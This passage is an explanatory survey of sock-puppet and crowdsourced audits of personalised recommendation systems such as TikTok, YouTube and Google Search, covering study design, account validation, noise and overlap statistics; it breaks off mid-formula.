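# Sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits of personalised algorithms: how they are designed and where they fail

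## What these audits are and where they came from

An algorithm audit is a study in which researchers repeatedly send inputs to an automated system, record the outputs, and infer from them how the system behaves and whom it might affect. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines the method in roughly these terms. Researchers have audited search engines, social media feeds, shopping sites and advertising systems. Two kinds of audit are suited to systems that show each person something different. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create and control accounts that each stand in for a chosen type of user. In a crowdsourced audit, they rely on many real people, who either carry out instructions or hand over records of what a platform showed them.

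Personalisation means choosing what to show a user based on that user's attributes and past behaviour. For example, a video app shows a new user a few clips. The user watches a cooking clip to the end and swipes past a football clip. The app logs both reactions and includes more cooking in the next batch, and the user's reactions to that batch change the one after it. TikTok's main feed, the For You page, needs both historical and real-time data about a user to function, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026).

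One person's screen is therefore weak evidence about the system behind it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), the paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, illustrates this with an example from YouTube. In 2012 a group of uploaders known as the "reply girls" made videos with their own cleavage in the thumbnail and marked them as responses to popular topical clips, so that YouTube would recommend them to people who had just watched those clips. A viewer who got such a recommendation after a political video could not tell whether it came from the uploader's trick, the viewer's own history or something else. It mattered to the public only if it happened to a great many viewers, and no single viewer could see whether it did. Metaxa and colleagues also point out that these algorithms change constantly, often without notice, and that nobody keeps a record of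 what users saw.

Audits are much easier when everyone sees the same page. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) studied r/popular, a public feed of trending posts on the discussion site Reddit. The study queried the feed for 11 months and needed no invented accounts.

Most audits use black-box access, where researchers can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code, data or model. In *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) distinguish this from grey-box access, where the operator reveals part of the inner workings, and white-box access, where the auditor can inspect and run everything. They write that black-box methods are the only ones available in most cases. An outsider can find a fault only by sending an input that triggers it, and may never guess that input without inside information. Showing that a system works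 correctly is even harder and generally requires white-box access.

### Landlords, employers and matched pairs

The term "audit" comes here from social science rather than accounting. According to Sandvig and colleagues, government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, describe an experiment from early in that decade. Pairs of observers, either white or from an ethnic minority, visited 25 apartment houses that had advertised for tenants, posing as couples looking for a home and all telling the same story. Of the white couples, 80% heard that an apartment was available, compared with less than half of the minority couples. A single refusal would have been weak evidence, since the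 apartment might already have been let, but the gap between matched groups pointed to discrimination.

A second form of the method uses written job applications instead of visitors. Researchers write applications with equal education and experience, randomly assign them names such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and count the replies. The applications can be identical except for the name, whereas human testers always differ in manner and looks. Testers may also know what the researchers hope to find and help to bring it about. However, only people can test what happens face to face. Online audits involve the same trade-off, since researchers can match two scripted accounts in all but one trait but can't do this with real people.

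These studies broke ordinary research ethics because the researchers lied to landlords and employers and wasted their time without their consent. Social scientists accepted this because discrimination is serious and hard to document any other way. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), the tradition also had strong roots in social justice and participatory action, so its aims went beyond measurement.

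Housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, but an algorithm audit usually examines one named company because online markets are far more concentrated. Sandvig and colleagues cite a Google search share of up to 98% in some countries. They expected audited companies to fight back, especially the guilty ones. They also expected auditors to need software built for each platform, because platforms differ in how they take requests and open accounts.

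Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues note in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (2025) that the term "algorithm audit" first referred to audits for discrimination and now also covers many other kinds of harmful behaviour by algorithms.

### The five designs of 2014

Sandvig and colleagues sketched five ways to carry out an audit of an internet platform.

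In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. A precedent dates from 1984, when a US regulator made flight-booking systems disclose their ranking criteria on request. American Airlines had been using its own system, SABRE, to push its flights up the screen. Apart from companies' refusal to share their code, the main drawback is that reading code alone reveals little about what it does, which depends on the data that go into it. For example, expert programmers disagreed about what the public part of Reddit's ranking code did.

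In a *noninvasive user audit*, researchers don't interfere with the platform. They ask users about their normal activity, or ask them to share their searches and the results. Because the researchers don't deliberately vary anything, it is hard to tell why one group got worse results than another. People also misremember and distort their answers, so the paper suggests using screenshots, saved pages or browser plug-ins instead of questionnaires.

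In a *scraping audit*, a program sends a platform repeated requests and stores the replies, without behaving like a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres on Netflix this way. Scraping audits also lack random assignment, so causes are hard to identify, and automated collection may break a site's terms of service or US computer-crime law.

The *sock-puppet audit* is closest to the matched job application. Programs impersonate users, usually through false accounts, and the researchers decide which trait differs between them. They can give an account a trait that people are reluctant to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The paper describes legal exposure as the main drawback, since researchers feed false data to a company without its consent. Enough false data might also disturb the system under study.

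A *crowdsourced audit* uses the same design, but with people instead of programs. Researchers might recruit them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pay each one to run particular searches, and collect the results. The main drawback is cost, which using volunteers could reduce. The paper calls the volunteer version a "collaborative audit".

### The forecast and what researchers went on to do

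Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most useful and promising of the five. They doubted that sock puppets would be workable in "very many important situations" because of the law, except where a company with nothing to hide gave its consent. They thought a program that posed as a user might be illegal, while hiring a person to make the same clicks probably was not, a distinction they considered absurd but real. They also saw little hope in having a few research assistants run test accounts by hand, because this would produce too little data.

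Two systematic reviews provide a check on the forecast. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) screened more than 500 papers and kept 62 audits, the earliest from 2012. *WEIRD Audits* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) used a broader search and found 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024.

| Design | Bandy: 62 audits | Urman and colleagues: 176 audits |
|---|---|---|
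| Scraping without a simulated user | 30 (48%) | 87 (49%) |
| Sock puppets / personalised scraping | 12 (19%) | 48 (27%) |
| Crowdsourcing | 16 (26%) | 32 (18%) |
| Carrier puppets / repurposing | 3 (5%) | 10 (6%) |
| Code audit | 4 (6%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Audit led by the platform itself | no such category | 3 (2%) |

The columns add up to more than the number of audits because some studies combined two designs. "Carrier puppet" and "repurposing" both refer to audits that use a platform's own functions, typically its advertising tools, and can therefore affect real users.

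Bandy's count fits the forecast, with human testers somewhat ahead of sock puppets. In the later count, sock puppets are ahead, because crowdsourced audits doubled while audits with simulated users quadrupled. This comparison calls for some caution, since the reviews cover many of the same early papers and define their categories differently. Urman and colleagues classified studies by whether they modelled a user with particular characteristics, rather than by whether they used an automated browser, because many modern sites require one even for plain scraping. That rule probably excludes some studies from the sock-puppet category, so it is unlikely to explain the growth there.

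The forecast about sock puppets looks too pessimistic. Researchers had used them before 2014, in a 2012 study of online prices and a 2013 study of Google search, and they continued to do so afterwards. In March 2020 a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But published papers give too favourable a picture, because a literature review misses audits that a university's lawyers stopped or a platform blocked in the first week. Bandy suspects that legal obstacles to scraping partly explain why Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and LinkedIn had received so little attention compared with Google, the subject of 30 of the 62 audits he reviewed. The law may have affected which platforms researchers chose more than whether they used sock puppets.

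Audits still cover a narrow range of platforms. Of the 176 audits, 67 examined Google Search, 31 examined YouTube and 5 examined TikTok. Most (132) explicitly focused on English-language material. About half did not simulate any particular user, so they provide little evidence about personalisation.

### How "crowdsourced" changed its meaning

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues described audits in which testers follow researchers' instructions. They called the testers confederates and compared the volunteers among them to secret shoppers. A healthy person could search for treatments for an illness, for example, or take on the identity of someone from another group. In much of the work now called "crowdsourced", people use a platform as they normally do and let researchers see the record, often through a browser extension. This is what Sandvig and colleagues called a noninvasive user audit, though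 they admitted that calling it an audit was "stretching a point".

The change was already under way in Bandy's review. He took his list of methods from the 2014 paper but left out the noninvasive user audit and added the carrier puppet. He defined crowdsourcing as hiring end users to test an algorithm, yet he included a study by Bashir and colleagues in which people reviewed the interest profiles that Google, Facebook and other firms had built about them. Participants rated only 27% of the listed interests as strongly relevant. The profiles had been built before the study began, so nobody had varied an input.

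The terminology for these audits is still unsettled. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) applies "crowdsourcing" or "collaborative" to audits with human participants generally. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* keeps the older label, dividing earlier TikTok audits into noninvasive user studies and sock-puppet audits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses the term "human-based audits", and *Why am I seeing this* (2024) separates real users from simulated ones. Harpenau and colleagues come closest to describing current practice, because their category of crowdsourced audit includes both people who follow instructions and people who behave as usual.

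Setting participants a task makes it easier to identify what caused a result than collecting records of their everyday use. If fifty testers in fifty cities type the same phrase into a search engine at the same hour, all using fresh browser profiles, location is a good candidate for whatever differs between their results. If fifty volunteers instead donate a month of their own searches, their results differ because they typed different things, clicked on different links, own different devices and live in different places, and the researcher can only partly separate these causes. Harpenau and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt causal claims about particular user attributes, and Sandvig and colleagues made much the same objection to noninvasive audits eleven years earlier. Volunteers are also seldom a cross-section of a platform's users. But their records show what some real people saw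 in ordinary use, which a set task cannot. Bandy credits crowdsourced audits with both real-world data and some room for causal inference, though the causal inference applies more to studies that set tasks, and the real-world data to those that collect everyday records.

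## How a sock-puppet audit is set up

Researchers build a sock-puppet audit in stages, and a mistake at an early stage can look like a finding at the end.

### The question and the persona

Researchers begin with a narrow question that identifies one factor to vary between accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* varied age to test whether TikTok complied with the EU Digital Services Act's ban on advertising to minors based on profiling. Each pair of accounts had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, with the same gender, interest, location and hours of use. The researchers kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect legal status rather than generational tastes. The adult account served as the control, which is identical to the test account except for the factor under study. Over ten days, the study ran three such pairs and found no sign that TikTok profiled minors for the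 ads it sells, but TikTok did show them influencer and brand promotions matched to their interests.

The persona is the set of traits and interests that an account represents. It can be as simple as one or two interests. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each bot was interested in gaming, food or both. Researchers can also copy a real person. Towards Data Science's *How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm* describes a 2020 audit that started from the 20 million accounts following members of the US Congress. The researchers drew 10,000 at random, sorted them into eight communities and picked the most central user in each. They checked that these users were not bots, then had one puppet follow the same accounts as each of them. The puppets' follow lists were realistic, but their other behaviour was not, since they only scrolled. Invented personas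 make it easier to vary one trait at a time, but they may not resemble any real user.

An account also needs a name and a date of birth. Researchers usually take care that an invented identity doesn't match a living person, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* used a language model to generate 100 plausible names for each persona. *You See It, They Don't* (Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber, 2026), an audit of Instagram comments, instead used gibberish usernames so that Instagram could infer nothing from them.

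### Account, place and device

A logged-in account lets researchers declare an age, follow people and build up a history over weeks, but setting one up can be difficult. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* planned 1,120 accounts and deployed 826, because the rest failed verification at sign-up. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts and had most of their trouble at first login, with accounts fairly stable once they were scrolling their feeds.

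A browser profile with no account is easier to set up. A site recognises it only by cookies, the small files the site stores in the browser. YouTube personalises recommendations for such visitors too. Researchers can discard the profile after each trial so that nothing carries over to the next. But they can't use it to follow other accounts or to give the site an age.

Researchers then set the language and time zone and choose a location. Most use a proxy server, a relay that makes the account appear to be where the relay is. Proxies are convenient, but they are not always where the seller says they are. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they reran earlier audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*. Pecher and colleagues lost an account after one day because they had registered it in the United States and it then appeared to be elsewhere. Putting a computer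 in the country avoids this problem but requires local partners.

An audit can use a platform's website or its phone app. The website is much easier to automate, and most TikTok audits have used it, although about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. After their audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request the records TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories matched the accounts' activity almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same records were missing for ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website. In a website audit that compares liking with watching, TikTok may therefore not have registered the likes. Auditing the app means running real or simulated phones and reading the data they exchange with the platform, which takes far more engineering. Even on the website, the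 rerun took about nine person-months.

### Training

In the training phase, the account simulates a user's interests so that the platform can learn them. Pecher and colleagues had each account search TikTok for its assigned topic, then watch 25 matching videos to the end, like them and bookmark them. They left the account idle for a day so that the recommender could update. The account then scrolled the For You page for up to an hour a day, continuing to engage with matching videos and skipping the rest after a second or two.

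Likes and follows raise counts that other users see and may affect what the platform promotes, while watching leaves little public trace. Likes and follows are also more explicit signals than watching, though researchers disagree about how much each one changes a feed. Some auditors use as few signals as possible so that they know what caused the result. For example, Nutakki and colleagues only followed politicians.

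Researchers must also decide whether the account follows a fixed script or reacts to what it sees. With a fixed list of videos, every copy of a persona has the same history, and other teams can repeat the training as long as the videos stay online. An account that reacts to its feed behaves more like a user, but the histories of two copies diverge as soon as the platform shows them different videos. It also needs a rule for deciding which videos match the persona's interests. Older audits matched hashtags, which many videos lack, and newer ones often use a language model to assess the description. In some tests, Mosnar and colleagues instead had accounts pick 25 of every 250 videos at random and watch them for longer, to see what effect watching has when it reflects no coherent interest.

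### Checking that the persona registered

If two trained accounts see the same thing, an auditor can't tell from this result alone whether the platform doesn't personalise that part of its service or never detected the difference between the accounts.

In an Instagram audit, Nutakki and colleagues created four accounts, a man and a woman for each major US party, and collected the top comments on 200 posts through connections in New York and Texas. On average, only 12% of comments differed between any two collections, and gender, politics and location explained little of the difference. The researchers point out that the accounts were new, so the algorithm may have had too little data on them. They had noticed that the feeds leaned towards each account's intended party, which suggests that Instagram had some data on its politics, but they set no threshold for how far the feeds had to lean.

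The climate accounts in the audit by Pecher and colleagues are harder to interpret. Eight accounts trained only on climate change, half of them accepting it and half denying it, came across six climate videos in 15 days. Eight accounts trained the same way on US politics saw 5,117 political videos. Pecher and colleagues describe the climate result as a "strong neutralising effect" and see signs that TikTok suppressed the topic. They may be right, especially as TikTok's search often refused climate queries. But TikTok may also have had few climate videos to offer. Or, because the accounts also watched every cooking video they met, TikTok may not have detected their interest in climate before cooking videos dominated their feeds. The politics accounts show that the training can work, but not that it worked for climate.

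Validation means checking, before the test, that the platform's output already reflects the persona. It works best when researchers check one part of the platform and test another. If they are testing the feed itself and the expected content is missing, they can't tell whether training failed or the platform held the content back. Requesting the account's data helps somewhat, because it shows which actions the platform recorded, though not whether the recommender used them.

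### Testing, recording and labelling

In the test phase, every account does the same thing, preferably at the same time, and a program records what the platform shows each one. Researchers have to decide how far down the feed to record. The Twitter puppets collected the first 50 tweets of both the ranked and the chronological timeline, twice a day for a month, on the grounds that people mostly engage with tweets near the top. A good record includes the items an account skipped, since the platform chose those too.

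Testing an account on a feed also trains it, because every video the account watches or skips is a new signal. Researchers can let the persona keep reacting and study how the feed develops, or find a way to read the list of upcoming videos without playing them.

The researchers then have to label the material. *The DSA's Blind Spot* used a model to label each video from three of its frames, recording whether it was an ad and, if so, what type. Two authors checked 113 videos and agreed with the model on about 90% of them. The study began with four pairs of accounts, but the researchers dropped the politics pair after it drifted into AI-made satire and Pakistani politics, which neither they nor the model could label well. Labelling errors do more damage when the same model also controls what the account watches. If the model misses a cooking video, the study doesn't count it, and an account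 meant to like cooking skips it, which signals to the platform that the user has lost interest.

### Partisan accounts in TikTok's comment sections

Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, asked whether people with different politics see different comments under the same video. They created 25 accounts with users aged 22 to 25. They trained ten to lean left and ten to lean right, and did not train the other five.

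In a pilot, the accounts passively watched many partisan videos, and their feeds barely changed. Yan and Wu then had each account search for a partisan channel by name and watch ten of its videos. Each side had five channels, matched by type and roughly by audience: a presidential candidate, two cable news outlets, an independent outlet and an influencer. The accounts watched 50 videos a day for three days. They never liked or followed anything, to avoid distorting public counts.

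To validate the accounts, the researchers requested batches of recommendations and closed the session before any video could play. They collected about 60 videos per account and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of those matched its assigned side than the opposing side. Accounts that failed got up to two more days of training. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training. The feeds of the left-leaning accounts were on average 45% left-leaning and 5% right-leaning, and those of the right-leaning accounts were 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning.

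These 17 accounts and the five untrained ones then opened 65 election videos from politically centrist channels, chosen because both sides were well represented in the comments. To compare which comments appeared in the top ten, the researchers used the Jaccard distance, which divides the number of comments that appear in only one of two lists by the number that appear in either, so identical sets score 0. The average distance stayed below 0.08 for every video, and accounts from opposite sides differed no more than accounts from the same side. To compare the order, the researchers counted the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. Most videos again showed little effect, but on about a quarter of the videos the order differed clearly more between the two sides than within each side.

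The validation step makes the null result about which comments appear much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. TikTok was already recommending partisan videos to these accounts, so a failure to detect their politics is an unlikely explanation. The comment system could still be using other signals, such as likes on comments, which the accounts never gave. The result also applies only to accounts that passed the check.

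Whether the reordering favours a user's own side is much less certain. Of the 14 videos with the strongest effect, only five had comments mixed enough to tell, and all five were from C-SPAN's channel. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top. The pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent.

### Cloned accounts and the "Not Interested" button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic they have tired of. Ideally, the same user would try both skipping the unwanted videos and pressing "Not Interested", each time from the same starting point. The researchers approximated this by cloning accounts. They ran the TikTok app on simulated phones and recorded what it reported to TikTok about each video watched or skipped. They then sent equivalent reports on behalf of new accounts, which acquired the same history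 without playing any videos.

The researchers checked the cloning method on an account that had watched cooking videos. They made four clones of it and recorded which 200 videos were queued next for each account, without playing them. The clones' queues contained far more cooking videos than those of three fresh accounts, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the original's queue or from each other. Cloning copies only what an account did on the feed, so the clones' histories lacked the 25 videos that accounts in the main experiment watched from search results at the start.

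The main experiment had three phases of 200 videos each and covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account watched every video on its topic and skipped the rest. By the end, 89 of the 200 videos were on the topic for cooking and for betting, and 76 for fitness. An untrained account saw 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics. The researchers then made four clones of the trained account. Two skipped everything, and two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the last phase, one clone from each pair resumed watching the topic while the other carried on as before. The researchers counted a relapse if the clone that resumed watching then saw significantly more of the topic than the other clone in its pair.

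A preliminary test with cooking showed how far apart the two methods can be. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used the button, which was no longer distinguishable from an untrained account. The full experiment, with five runs per topic, was less clear-cut:

| Topic | Button beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
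|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button usually works better, even though these accounts had just watched the video to the end. But TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know it exists. Unlike people, the clones also never took up a new interest, which might have pushed the old one out of the feed. The language model that chose their videos missed about a fifth of cooking videos in a test against human labels, so the cooking figures are probably too low.

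### Single-use profiles in Kyrgyzstan

The question in *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) came from earlier fieldwork with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, in which parents blamed YouTube for their children's preference for Russian over Kyrgyz. The audit used Firefox profiles with Kyrgyz as the preferred language and no YouTube account. Each profile was used for only one trial. The computers were physically in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village in a region where almost nobody speaks Russian as a first language.

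Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos by hand. Two students judged each video independently, and a third broke ties. At nine cents per judgement, this comes to roughly $1,900 before tie-breaks. The researchers had considered automatic labelling, but no public model could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, and YouTube's translated titles often hid a video's real language.

In both Bishkek and Kochkor, 232 profiles with no history opened the homepage. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek. Kochkor had slightly more Russian than Kyrgyz videos, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The two places did not differ significantly in either language. Search results were less evenly split between the languages. Even with equal numbers of queries in each language, terms that interest children returned more Russian and fewer Kyrgyz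 videos than terms that interest adults. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for "TikTok", mostly returned Russian videos.

For the browsing test, each profile first watched ten videos that fitted one of four personas, a child or an adult watching in Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight random steps, either opening a recommendation or returning to the homepage, and the program recorded the top six suggestions at each step. The Russian-language child profile kept getting mostly Russian videos, and the Kyrgyz-language adult profile kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. Kyrgyz videos were at first the most common suggestions for the Kyrgyz-language child profile, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words had both overtaken them.

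There was no separate validation phase, but the first browsing step served much the same purpose. It showed that YouTube had detected the child profile's preference for Kyrgyz before its recommendations drifted to other languages. Some of that drift may come from the design, because a profile that clicks at random soon opens videos in other languages, whereas a child who wanted Kyrgyz might not. Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, since the Kyrgyz adult profile also clicked at random and kept getting Kyrgyz videos. A shortage of material doesn't explain the drift either, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of children's videos in Kyrgyz.

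The researchers also tested a remedy that parents could use. A profile watched ten videos as a Kyrgyz-speaking adult, paused for five minutes as if handing over the phone, and then watched ten as a child. Recommendations in Kyrgyz were more common than on a child's own device, even when the child watched in Russian.

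## Telling personalisation apart from noise

Two accounts with the same persona, running the same script at the same moment, usually still see different things. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning account have only half their videos in common, politics may not be the reason, because two left-leaning accounts might overlap just as little. Auditors use "noise" to mean differences unrelated to the factor under study, and they have to measure it before they can attribute anything to personalisation.

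### Why identical accounts see different things

Some noise comes from timing and infrastructure. If one account loads its feed an hour after its twin, it can get videos uploaded in between. Large services also run on many data centres whose records are not always synchronised, so the same search can return different results depending on which centre handles it. A service can also misjudge an account's location without the auditor noticing. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) describe renting 22 machines in one Amazon data centre in Virginia. Google sent British links to nine of them, probably because a faulty database placed them in the UK.

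Earlier activity can also change later results, an effect auditors call carry-over. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. To measure how long carry-over lasts, they ran two browsers side by side. One searched for "test", waited, and then searched for "touring", while the other searched only for "touring". When the wait was under ten minutes, the browsers shared an average of seven results out of ten, and the first browser's results included pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. Bing and DuckDuckGo did not show it.

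The researchers therefore left 11 minutes between searches. *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* (Hoang et al., 2015) used the same gap in its Google study, although the gap was based on a measurement from 2012. Waiting is less useful on a video platform that keeps learning from a profile's history, so Escher and colleagues used each profile only once.

Recommenders also explore, showing a user some items of uncertain appeal to learn from the reaction. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of real users' TikTok data, which found that 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised. Some of the rest may have been shown because they were popular or new, rather than at random. Exploration matters more on a feed than in search because one chance item can lead to more like it, as when an account watches a stray boxing clip and TikTok sends it more boxing.

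Finally, platforms run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare how they behave. Metaxa and colleagues point out that platforms use A/B tests to study users, whereas auditors study the system. These tests are a particularly awkward source of noise for outside auditors. Differences between servers tend to average out over many requests, but an account can stay in the same experimental group for months.

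### TikTok's withheld safety feature

An experiment that became public in August 2026 shows how large such a group can be. In 2021 TikTok changed its recommender to break up runs of potentially harmful videos, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. TikTok wanted to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics, according to a confidential 2023 company document that came out in litigation and is described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). The test, which TikTok called a "backtest", ran for up to a year (Stanciuc, 2026, *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*).

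In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. According to a 2026 letter from U.S. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, it did not disclose that some users would go without this protection. One of the minors in that group, a 16-year-old from New York, was randomly assigned to it in January 2022 and died by suicide the next month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and almost 10% broke its rules. One user's feed can't show how much the safeguard would have changed, and the senators asked TikTok for the full comparison between users with and without it.

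Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some traffic on "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users. In its lawsuit, New York also alleges that in a separate 2023 experiment, thousands of users switched on Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations, and got a version that did nothing (Jones, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, 2026). An auditor who tested the tool with a single account in that group would have concluded that it was broken for everyone.

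Suppose TikTok had assigned an auditor's accounts to the 10% group at the same rate as everyone else's. Two accounts would have landed in different groups 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and some of the difference between their feeds would then have come from the experiment. The other 82% of the time, both would have been in the same group, and comparing their feeds would not have revealed the experiment. Even with ten accounts, there would have been a 35% chance that none was in the group without the safeguard. Collecting more videos from the same accounts would not have helped, because each account would have stayed in its group.

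### Running one account twice

The standard way to separate personalisation from noise is to run at least two identical control accounts at the same time as the test account. Only differences beyond those between the controls count as personalisation. Hannák and colleagues introduced this method to the study of web search in a 2013 paper, which they extended in a 2017 article. In 2013 there was much concern about "filter bubbles" but little measurement of how much search results differed between people.

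In one audit of Google Search, all the accounts ran the same search at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses and through one fixed Google server. Each test also included a duplicate of one account. The gender test, for example, used a male account, one marked "other" and two identical female accounts. Each made the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts' results had to be noise, so gender mattered only if the other accounts' results differed from theirs by more than that.

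Only location and whether the user was logged in made a measurable difference. Gender, age, browser and a month of searching and clicking in character did not, though the researchers acknowledged that a longer experiment might have detected an effect of search history.

The researchers also applied the method to real people, recruiting 200 Google users and 100 Bing users on Mechanical Turk. Each person's browser ran 80 searches through a relay that the researchers controlled. For every search, the relay ran the same query in parallel from two fresh accounts, which served as controls. On Google, a person's results differed from a control's 11.7 percentage points more often than the two controls' results differed from each other. On Bing the figure was 15.8 points. The Google figure may be too low, because the relay needed an unencrypted connection, on which Google switched off some personalisation.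 Much of the remaining personalisation was based on location. Google returned results for the participants' home areas even though all their searches reached it from the relay's address.

A single duplicate account is good at detecting noise that varies from one request to the next, but much worse at detecting differences that persist with an account, because one pair of accounts gives only one comparison. In their TikTok audit, Mosnar and colleagues included a test with two identically configured accounts and repeated some of their tests with new accounts.

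### Measuring overlap

To compare two feeds, auditors often use Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items the feeds share by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = shared items / all distinct items

The Jaccard index, J, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Yan and Wu used the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, on TikTok comments.

Suppose two control accounts see 50 videos each and share 30. Together they have seen 50 + 50 − 30 = 70 distinct videos, so their Jaccard similarity is J = 30/70 = 0.43. A test account also sees 50 videos but shares only 20 with a control, so J = 20/80 = 0.25. An auditor with only one control would report a distance (1 − J) of 0.75 and might attribute all of it to personalisation. But the distance between the two controls is already 0.57, which leaves only 0.18 to explain.

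The score of 0.18 means that the test account shares ten fewer videos with a control than the controls share with each other, which is 20% of its feed, not 18%. If the controls had been identical, losing ten shared videos would have lowered J from 1 to 0.67, a drop of 0.33. The same change in a feed therefore gives a smaller score on a noisier platform, so auditors should be careful when comparing scores between platforms. In the Google study, searches from different US states had an average similarity of 0.91, which is what an auditor would get if one result in ten changed on every second search.

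Jaccard similarity ignores order, so Hannák and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of items in two ranked lists. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1. In a pilot, two identical browsers had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.998 on Google but a tau of only 0.88, which for ten results means about three of the 45 pairs were in a different order. The noise was almost entirely in the ranking, so an audit has to find a larger difference in ranking than in which results appear before attributing it to personalisation.

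Item-by-item overlap can fail on a platform with a huge catalogue. Two cooking accounts might each see 50 cooking videos with none in common. Their similarity would be 0, the same as for a cooking account and a football account. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the share of videos on each topic, but they still need identical control accounts to show how much that share varies by chance.

### Comparing groups of accounts

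With several accounts per persona, an auditor can average over many pairs of accounts. The within-group difference is the average distance between accounts with the same persona, and the across-group difference is the average distance between accounts with different personas. For example, four left-leaning and four right-leaning accounts give 12 within-group pairs and 16 across-group pairs. The auditor estimates personalisation by subtracting the within-group difference from the across-group difference.

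A permutation test checks whether the gap between the feeds of left-wing and right-wing accounts could be due to chance. If politics made no difference to the feed, the labels "left" and "right" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them among the accounts would produce gaps of about the same size. The auditor calculates the gap for every possible arrangement of the labels, or for several thousand random ones if there are too many. The p-value is the proportion of these arrangements, including the original, that have a gap at least as large as the original gap.

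The number of accounts limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. There are 70 ways to label four of eight accounts "left", but swapping the two labels doesn't change the size of the gap between the groups, so only 35 labellings are distinct. If the real labelling gives the largest gap, p = 1/35, or about 0.03. With three accounts per group, there are only ten distinct labellings, so p can't fall below 0.1 however different the feeds are.

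In a matched design, the auditor swaps labels only within each pair. The four pairs of minors and adults with which *The DSA's Blind Spot* began allow 16 arrangements, so even a one-sided test across accounts could not give a p-value below 0.0625. The study can describe what those accounts saw, but so few accounts are weak evidence about minors on TikTok in general.

Testing many items also raises the risk of mistaking chance differences for personalisation. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 65 videos in Yan and Wu's comment audit would show a difference between left- and right-leaning accounts by chance alone. Yan and Wu found a clear difference in comment order on about a quarter of the videos, which is well above that number. But the same accounts viewed every video, so an oddity in one account could have affected many of the comparisons.

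### Why accounts are the sample

The permutation test shuffles accounts rather than posts because posts in the same feed are not independent. They share a history and perhaps a place in a platform experiment. Statisticians describe this resemblance with the within-account correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that lies between accounts. They correct for it with the design effect:

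design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

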